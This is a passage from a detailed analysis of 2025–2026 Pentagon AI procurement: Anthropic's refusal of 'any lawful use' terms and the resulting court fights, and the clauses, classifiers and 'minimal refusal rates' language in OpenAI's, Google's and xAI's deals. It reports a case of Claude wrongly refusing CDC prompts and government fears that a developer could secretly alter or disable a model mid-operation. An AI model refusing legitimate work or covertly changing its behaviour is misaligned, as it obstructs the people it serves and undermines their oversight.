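The Pentagon initially committed far less than these ceilings. OpenAI's agreement started with $1.9 million, less than 1% of its maximum, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that the awards were "other transaction agreements", which pay for research and prototypes and are not subject to all the rules that govern ordinary contracts. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that such agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models for safety before the awards, but did not get a full answer.

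The Intercept sued for the contract papers and in September 2026 reported on more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

The companies also agreed to do a good deal besides supplying models:

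- They would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and what future ones might do.
- In return, they could receive test data for military tasks, along with briefings on operations, threats and plans for adopting AI.
- Their engineers and policy experts would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.
- They would forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise".
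- Google would also brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI, and run seminars on deploying it responsibly.

Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to get independent assessments too, but a weaker one for doing without the companies' forecasts, since nobody else knows as much about unfinished models.

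The four agreements shared a passage about refining models for problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, concluded that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She thought the papers cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended in public. The quoted language doesn't establish that much, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck as well as a weapon, and Anthropic's original terms with the Pentagon included its limits on use. But the term "warfighting" makes it hard to believe that the companies were selling only office software.

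A usage policy limits what customers do with a model, so it has little bearing on much of this work. It doesn't determine whether the developer's own engineers may help an army plan, or what they may teach it. Google's 2018 principles did apply to the company's own conduct, since they listed what it would not "design or deploy", but Google dropped that list five months before the July awards.

OpenAI's October 2025 approval requirement gave it back some control over the customer's purpose. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept adding to what it was buying. It redacted the new items from the released papers, but The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract sought models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft. Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating such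 an addition, an amendment to put Claude on classified networks under the agreement, when they fell out over "any lawful use".

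## Anthropic's refusal to allow "any lawful use" by the Pentagon

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude by putting it on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the model's use and accept a term letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, both of which had been in its terms with the Pentagon from the start. Much of what we know about the next few months comes from the August 2026 ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who had the emails, the sworn statements and the government's own file.

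### From emails to an ultimatum

Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, traded draft contract language by email. Lin described the exchanges as consistently respectful. Amodei defended the two limits by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

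On January 9, 2026, five weeks into these emails, Pete Hegseth made the demand official policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The instruction was in a passage on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael now had less room to bargain, because any special term for Anthropic would depart from the secretary's written order. But he was still sending Anthropic revised language on March 4, so he seems to have thought some wording could satisfy both sides.

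Both sides also made their case in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies' own abuse of AI, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth told the press that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". These statements became important in court, where the judges had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its contract terms or for what it said about them.

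Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and expressed no worry about the security of its models. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

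These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. They make more sense as two ways of pressing for the same concession, in which case the designation was a bargaining tool rather than a finding about risk.

Anthropic refused on February 26. In his public statement, Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

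### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier that adds limits beyond the law gets a veto over lawful operations. Its best evidence was Michael's account of the December meeting about real-time calls for exceptions. He took Anthropic's position as a demand for a role in approving operations, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions fit, because a supplier that can waive a limit on request can also refuse. Offering exceptions therefore strengthened the complaint about a veto, because a commander can plan around a fixed limit but not around a phone call whose outcome is unknown.

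The government's lawyers also feared that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it, to suit the company's own moral views. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, and a customer can't tell how it will behave just by inspecting its files. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post carried by WFMD that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds the company's technology into sensitive systems.

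The government's one documented example of Claude obstructing an agency's work is from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The example shows that a developer's safeguards can accidentally obstruct legitimate government work, but it gives no reason to think that Anthropic would deliberately hide a refusal.

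### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's usage policy describes the restricted uses as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons is like a crane's maximum load. The manufacturer sets the limit because it knows where the product fails, and doing so doesn't amount to taking control of the customer's work.

The comparison doesn't work for surveillance, where the worry is partly that Claude would be too good at it. Anthropic argued that "lawful" is an outdated standard because legislators wrote the rules before a machine could assemble a file on everyone. Even if Congress should update the law, Anthropic can't do so itself, and the only part of the problem it controls is what it sells.

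Besides raising concerns about reliability and outdated law, Anthropic said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A better model or a new privacy law might therefore not have ended the disagreement, which could reasonably matter to a customer planning years ahead.

Neither side's argument required more than ending the business relationship, since the Pentagon could refuse to buy a restricted model and Anthropic could refuse to sell an unrestricted one. The lawsuits were about the government's further actions.

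### The orders of February 27 and March 3

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, and declared the decision final. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

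Agencies with no military role also complied, including the government's personnel office and the housing finance regulator. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The official justification came after Friday, February 27. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become a threat to national security because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role, used the talks for publicity, and questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The last charge rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software supplier. The government's file doesn't show whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal, that it was right,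 or that Claude was capable of the task. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from the defence legislation for 2011 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) says that it did not receive the actual determination under the 2018 act until March 19.

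| Government action | Effect on Anthropic | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | No sales to any federal agency | California court barred most of the agencies it had sued from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, February 27 | No business of any kind with military contractors | Struck down; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, March 3 | Excluded from contracts for national security systems | Struck down on August 27 |
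| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713, March 3 | Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The orders threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of one customer. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

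### The California court: retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the orders on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on matters of public concern. The main question was whether Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial motive for the orders, and Lin found evidence in the orders that it had. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its statements to the press among the factors that raised the risk.

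The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. This was a serious argument, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government had acted only when it rejected the contract term. Lin gave two reasons for rejecting it:

- The two limits had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk until the disagreement became public.
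- The government now said that it feared secret changes to the model, which Anthropic could make whatever it had signed. Accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed that risk, so the refusal to accept them couldn't explain the designation.

The first reason is stronger. The Pentagon could answer the second by arguing that a supplier's refusal reveals its attitude, and that a willing supplier is less likely to sabotage its customer.

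The government also asked why it would have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin concluded that Michael was trying to reach a deal by email while Hegseth and Trump made an example of the company in public. She thought it plausible that the government would have quietly signed a deal after punishing the company.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the factual case against it and no chance to respond. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. A hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no technical means of doing so. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on March 17, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger that a future version might contain something harmful.

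### The California court: the statute

Under the older statute, a supply chain risk exists when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add a harmful function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On that reading, Anthropic's conduct was nearly the opposite of what Congress was targeting, because the company had told its customer in writing which uses it objected to.

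Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The statute requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. He sent six congressional committees identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

One of the government's arguments was better than Lin allowed. The Pentagon said that ending its own contracts wouldn't solve the problem, because Claude could still reach its systems inside a subcontractor's product. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. But the rule Lin cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might argue that Claude is one. The Pentagon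 may therefore need a special power to keep an unwanted model out of its systems, though that wouldn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its own payroll.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority at all for his order, and ruled against the company on some claims over agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

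### The D.C. Circuit: "what", not "why"

From early on, the three judges in Washington saw the case differently. On April 8 they declined to suspend the exclusion and said that Anthropic's refusal had prompted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of the model that "it might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it.

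According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk in keeping Claude in its information systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors had put it there. The result depended largely on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 act, which covers attempts to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote this list with hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so it should apply only to people with bad intentions.

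The majority disagreed. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the main steps of the majority's reasoning. To "manipulate" something can simply mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" can simply mean "to decline to grant or allow", so neither word implies malice. The majority therefore considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The argument seems to be that a supplier creates the kind of risk the act describes if it controls how its model behaves and insists on withholding some lawful uses, even if its reasons are admirable.

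Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the history of the act, Henderson concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The dissent also spelled out what the majority's definition implies. A contractor that is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did fit the act's definition. The passages that CCIA quotes from the dissent point the other way.)

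The wording partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, and a company can extract data without malice, which supports the majority. But sabotage implies bad intent, and "otherwise" usually introduces more of the same kind of thing, which supports Henderson. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, written for the national security law publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat.

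Suppose a company sells mapping software to the army under a licence that openly forbids using it to guide missiles. This isn't a supply chain risk on Lin's reading of the older statute or Henderson's reading of the newer one, because the company has hidden nothing. The army can accept the clause or buy other software. On the majority's reading, it could well be a risk if the company can make the software reject missile coordinates. If the clause is only a contractual promise and the software works for any purpose, it is harder to say that the company has manipulated anything.

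Anthropic's position resembles both versions of the example. It did not control the Claude models already on Pentagon systems, so the limits on those models were only a written promise. Anthropic does control the training of future models and could in principle build a limit into one, but the Pentagon would test that model before using it and could decline to install it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

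The two courts reached different results partly because they were applying different statutes. After losing in California, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The older law requires an "adversary" and ends its list of acts with "subvert", which is hard to apply to an open disagreement, while the newer law's list ends with "manipulate". A judge could accept both results without contradiction, at least on what the statutes mean.

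The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The majority in Washington found that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit under the 2018 act "or the Constitution", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes it. Hegseth had made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memorandum, yet Lin had found retaliation and a denial of due process.

The cases differed in scope, which probably explains some of this. Lin was also judging the posts of February 27, which contain the most hostile language and reached far beyond the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. The courts also differed over how far to trust the government. The D.C. Circuit majority said that judgements about national security call for "more deference". Lin accepted that principle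 but found nothing specific to defer to, because the government had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

### How far the government may go

Neither court said that Anthropic had to accept "any lawful use", and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company that refuses. The government never tested whether it could compel the company under the Defense Production Act, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

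No statute lets the government order contractors to cut all ties with a supplier, as its own lawyers conceded. Under Lin's ruling, it also can't expel a company from the whole federal market as punishment for criticism. But for now the 2018 act lets it keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's systems, even when a contractor would have chosen that supplier and even if the supplier's only offence is an openly stated contractual limit. An AI company that keeps such a limit therefore risks losing business from defence contractors as well as from the Pentagon.

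That last power may not survive, because Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support a week later.

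The court had not decided on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also give the full court reasons to step in.

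The California case could also change. The government appealed against Lin's provisional March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, Lin made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a seven-day delay. Any appeal against that decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

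## The contracts that accepted "any lawful use"

OpenAI has never published the full text of its February 27, 2026 agreement for classified work. It quoted two paragraphs of it in a blog post on February 28 and added two sentences on March 2. Most of the public argument about the deal is over what those roughly 260 words mean.

### The February clauses

The excerpt begins by permitting the Pentagon to use the model "for all lawful purposes", as long as it respects the law, the needs of its operations and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". These conditions do little to limit the permission. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) point out in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the Pentagon decides what its own operations require and could probably set the protocols too.

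The clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. It likewise bars the model from making other high-stakes decisions only where those rules reserve them for a person. The main rule that might require human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to a Department of Defense summary, designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That doesn't plainly require anyone to approve each strike, so the clause may have forbidden very little even on the day OpenAI signed it.

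For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches), two statutes, an executive order and its own directives. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents), so monitoring under some constraint is presumably allowed. The Pentagon may not use the model for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the army out of most policing, "and other applicable law" permit it. That exception is large because the Insurrection Act already lets a president send troops to suppress unrest.

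The critics read each clause as tied to the outside rules in force on the day of use. The table applies that reading to all the published terms, including those added in March.

| Term | Rule it depends on | Who could change the rule | What the term would then forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Applicable law | Mainly Congress | Only what the new law forbids |
| Autonomous weapons | Any law or policy requiring human control | The Pentagon, for its own policy | Nothing, if no rule still required human control |
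| High-stakes decisions | The same | The same | Only decisions that still needed a person's approval |
| Weapons testing | Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023 | The Pentagon | Skipping whatever tests the new version required |
| Private information | Fourth Amendment, statutes, executive order, directives | Congress, the president and the Pentagon, but none of them alone can change the amendment | Unreasonable searches, and whatever the other rules still barred |
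| Monitoring of US persons | The same | The same | Monitoring outside whatever constraints remained |
| Domestic law enforcement | Posse Comitatus Act and other law | Congress | Whatever policing Congress still barred |
| Deliberate surveillance of Americans (March) | "Applicable laws", three of them named | Congress, for the statutes | Disputed; perhaps the same as now |
| Use by the NSA and similar agencies (March) | None | OpenAI and the Pentagon, by a new agreement | The same as now |

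Repeating the law in a contract can give a company grounds to object when the government breaks that law. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the same act breached its contract.

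### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

OpenAI rejects the critics' reading. It says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the rules later loosen. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

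Howard and Versweyveld reply that American courts read such phrases the other way. Their best case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised some savings banks favourable accounting treatment, in contracts that also required the banks to comply with all applicable statutes. Congress then abolished the treatment. By their account, the Supreme Court held that the compliance clause obliged the banks to obey new laws and did not preserve the old ones. Parties who want to preserve old law write a "freezing clause", and OpenAI's excerpt doesn't contain one.

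Another of their cases, *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), fits less well. A couple lost their free lifetime rail passes because Congress had banned free passes, which shows that a contract can't permit something a later law forbids. OpenAI claims that its contract will still forbid certain uses if a later law permits them. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, as Anthropic asked the Pentagon to do, so OpenAI's claim depends on whether the Pentagon made it such a promise.

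The date attached to Directive 3000.09 is the best evidence that the contract is tied to that version of the directive. Tillipman thinks the date suggests this, but calls the support limited without the language that brings the directive into the agreement. Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence only describes the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, that sentence covers only testing. The limit on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

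The disagreement soon mattered in practice. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing. If a new version shortens the tests, on OpenAI's reading the Pentagon must still put OpenAI's models through the 2023 tests while it runs shorter ones on other companies' models.

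A contract that follows changes in the law can also become stricter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If Congress required human control by law, the weapons clause would automatically include that requirement, whereas a clause tied to the law on a fixed date would not.

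### The March additions

The February text protected only "private information". That left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the Pentagon might buy from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that such purchases are legal. Mulligan had told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to make them. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* showed that she was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant and with its lawyers' approval.

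After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, Sam Altman renegotiated the contract with Emil Michael. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. The new wording also includes the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data.

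The ban starts with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, says that the phrase could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional on the law, and she leans towards the conditional reading, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limit. The sentence about purchased data supports the other reading. Buying the data is already legal, so a ban on using it to track Americans would achieve little if it allowed whatever the law allowed. If the ban applies regardless of what the law allows, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to one of the two limits it had refused Anthropic. The wording is broader in one respect, because it doesn't mention "mass" surveillance. Read literally, it would stop the Pentagon from using the model to track a single soldier suspected of spying, which gives the Pentagon a reason to prefer the conditional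 reading.

"Intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the clause on any reading. Suppose an analyst asks the model to work out, from purchased phone data, whom a foreign diplomat meets in Houston. Most of the people on the resulting list will be Americans, but the analyst was tracking the diplomat. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and have long treated it as lawful. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers from existing databases as "surveillance" at all. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

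OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This rule excludes particular customers, although the contract otherwise limits uses. The NSA could not use the model even for routine office work, while an army command could use it to analyse intercepted foreign calls. The rule cites no law, so a change in the law would not weaken it. But the announcement mentions only use "by" these agencies, not use for them, so a military command could perhaps run an analysis and give them the results.

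It is also unclear whether the contract contains the rule. OpenAI published the surveillance language as contract text but only reported the Pentagon's affirmation. Carson didn't believe the rule was in the contract, because it would keep the model from analysts busy with the war in Iran. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

### Safeguards outside the contract

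OpenAI says the contract's wording is only part of the protection, and the rest is technical. The model runs only in the cloud, inside what OpenAI calls its safety stack. OpenAI controls the stack and can update its classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. The company does not install its models on "edge devices", hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the Pentagon use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

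OpenAI argues that this protects its red lines better than a contract alone could. A classifier can stop a request before the model answers, whereas a supplier that relies on a usage policy has to trust the customer or find out about a breach afterwards. OpenAI said other developers had reduced their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, "including Anthropic's".

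Tillipman agrees that the technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, largely because the legal remedies are weak. A dispute with the government usually takes months or years and ends with a payment. Papers obtained by The Intercept present the February deal as an amendment to OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement, which falls outside the ordinary contract-disputes law, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a breach, but the breach would already have happened, and the government might resist the termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

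The argument about edge devices is less convincing. OpenAI says that powering fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could choose targets from sensor feeds and send the coordinates to a drone that carries only an autopilot. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. If so, OpenAI's cloud could host the most important part of a weapon system, and the company would have to rely on its classifiers to detect it.

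The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over software that may block some of them. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail, and the published text doesn't settle it. The Pentagon seems to want no such blocks, since Hegseth's January memorandum tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The government's purchasing agency has drafted a similar rule for civilian contracts, which would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Altman seemed to be relying on commercial strength more than on a contractual right when he told staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them".

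The arrangement is strange given Michael's warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. OpenAI runs its model itself and can change the classifiers at any time, so it has far more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Perhaps the Pentagon objected more to an openly stated veto than to a technical one, or perhaps unpublished terms restrict what OpenAI may do.

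The OpenAI staff are a doubtful safeguard. Under the February 27 document, which The Intercept obtained, they help government employees set up and use the system, and OpenAI may send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer there might well notice a misuse, but whether the engineer could stop or report it may depend on a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely.

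### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept published a version of the contract, labelled P00003, that seemed to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. It listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI said it had never agreed to this language. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and it was not in the signed agreement. The Pentagon said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

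There are some reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate form, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

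Still, a mix-up is plausible. Drafts of an amendment often carry the same number as the final text, so the February 6 form doesn't show which wording the parties signed. OpenAI's denial is also categorical, and the correct document would disprove it if it were false. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted. The February 27 version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

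Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. It might mean something milder, because the consumer version of ChatGPT won't help prioritise targets for airstrikes, and any model that an air force used for targeting would have to refuse less. OpenAI could train such a model and still run separate classifiers that block domestic surveillance. But the model's own refusals would no longer be a backup if a classifier missed something.

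### What Google, xAI and others accepted

xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" before OpenAI did, in a deal for Grok that Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on February 23. Google followed in late April by amending its existing Pentagon contract to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

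Google's terms seem to be looser than OpenAI's. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, relying on a report in The Information, says the parties agreed that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...", but that Google cannot veto how the government uses it. Read literally, that wording could allow mass surveillance as long as somebody oversees it. It is also unclear what oversight would count as "appropriate". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee the operator of an AI weapon at least five seconds to think, because with less time a person may approve whatever the machine proposes.

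Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If OpenAI really has full discretion over its own settings, this is the most important difference between the two deals. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Fortune (2026) reports that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A firm can evidently accept any lawful use of its general model and still decline to build a particular weapon, since Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

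On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI's parent) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle, says the agreed purpose is "lawful operational use" and presumes that the others accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That presumption may be hasty, since Google's terms already differed. A Pentagon official also said that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts, the Miami Herald reported. Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one unnamed company told reporters its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

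| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Companies added in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" | "Lawful operational use" |
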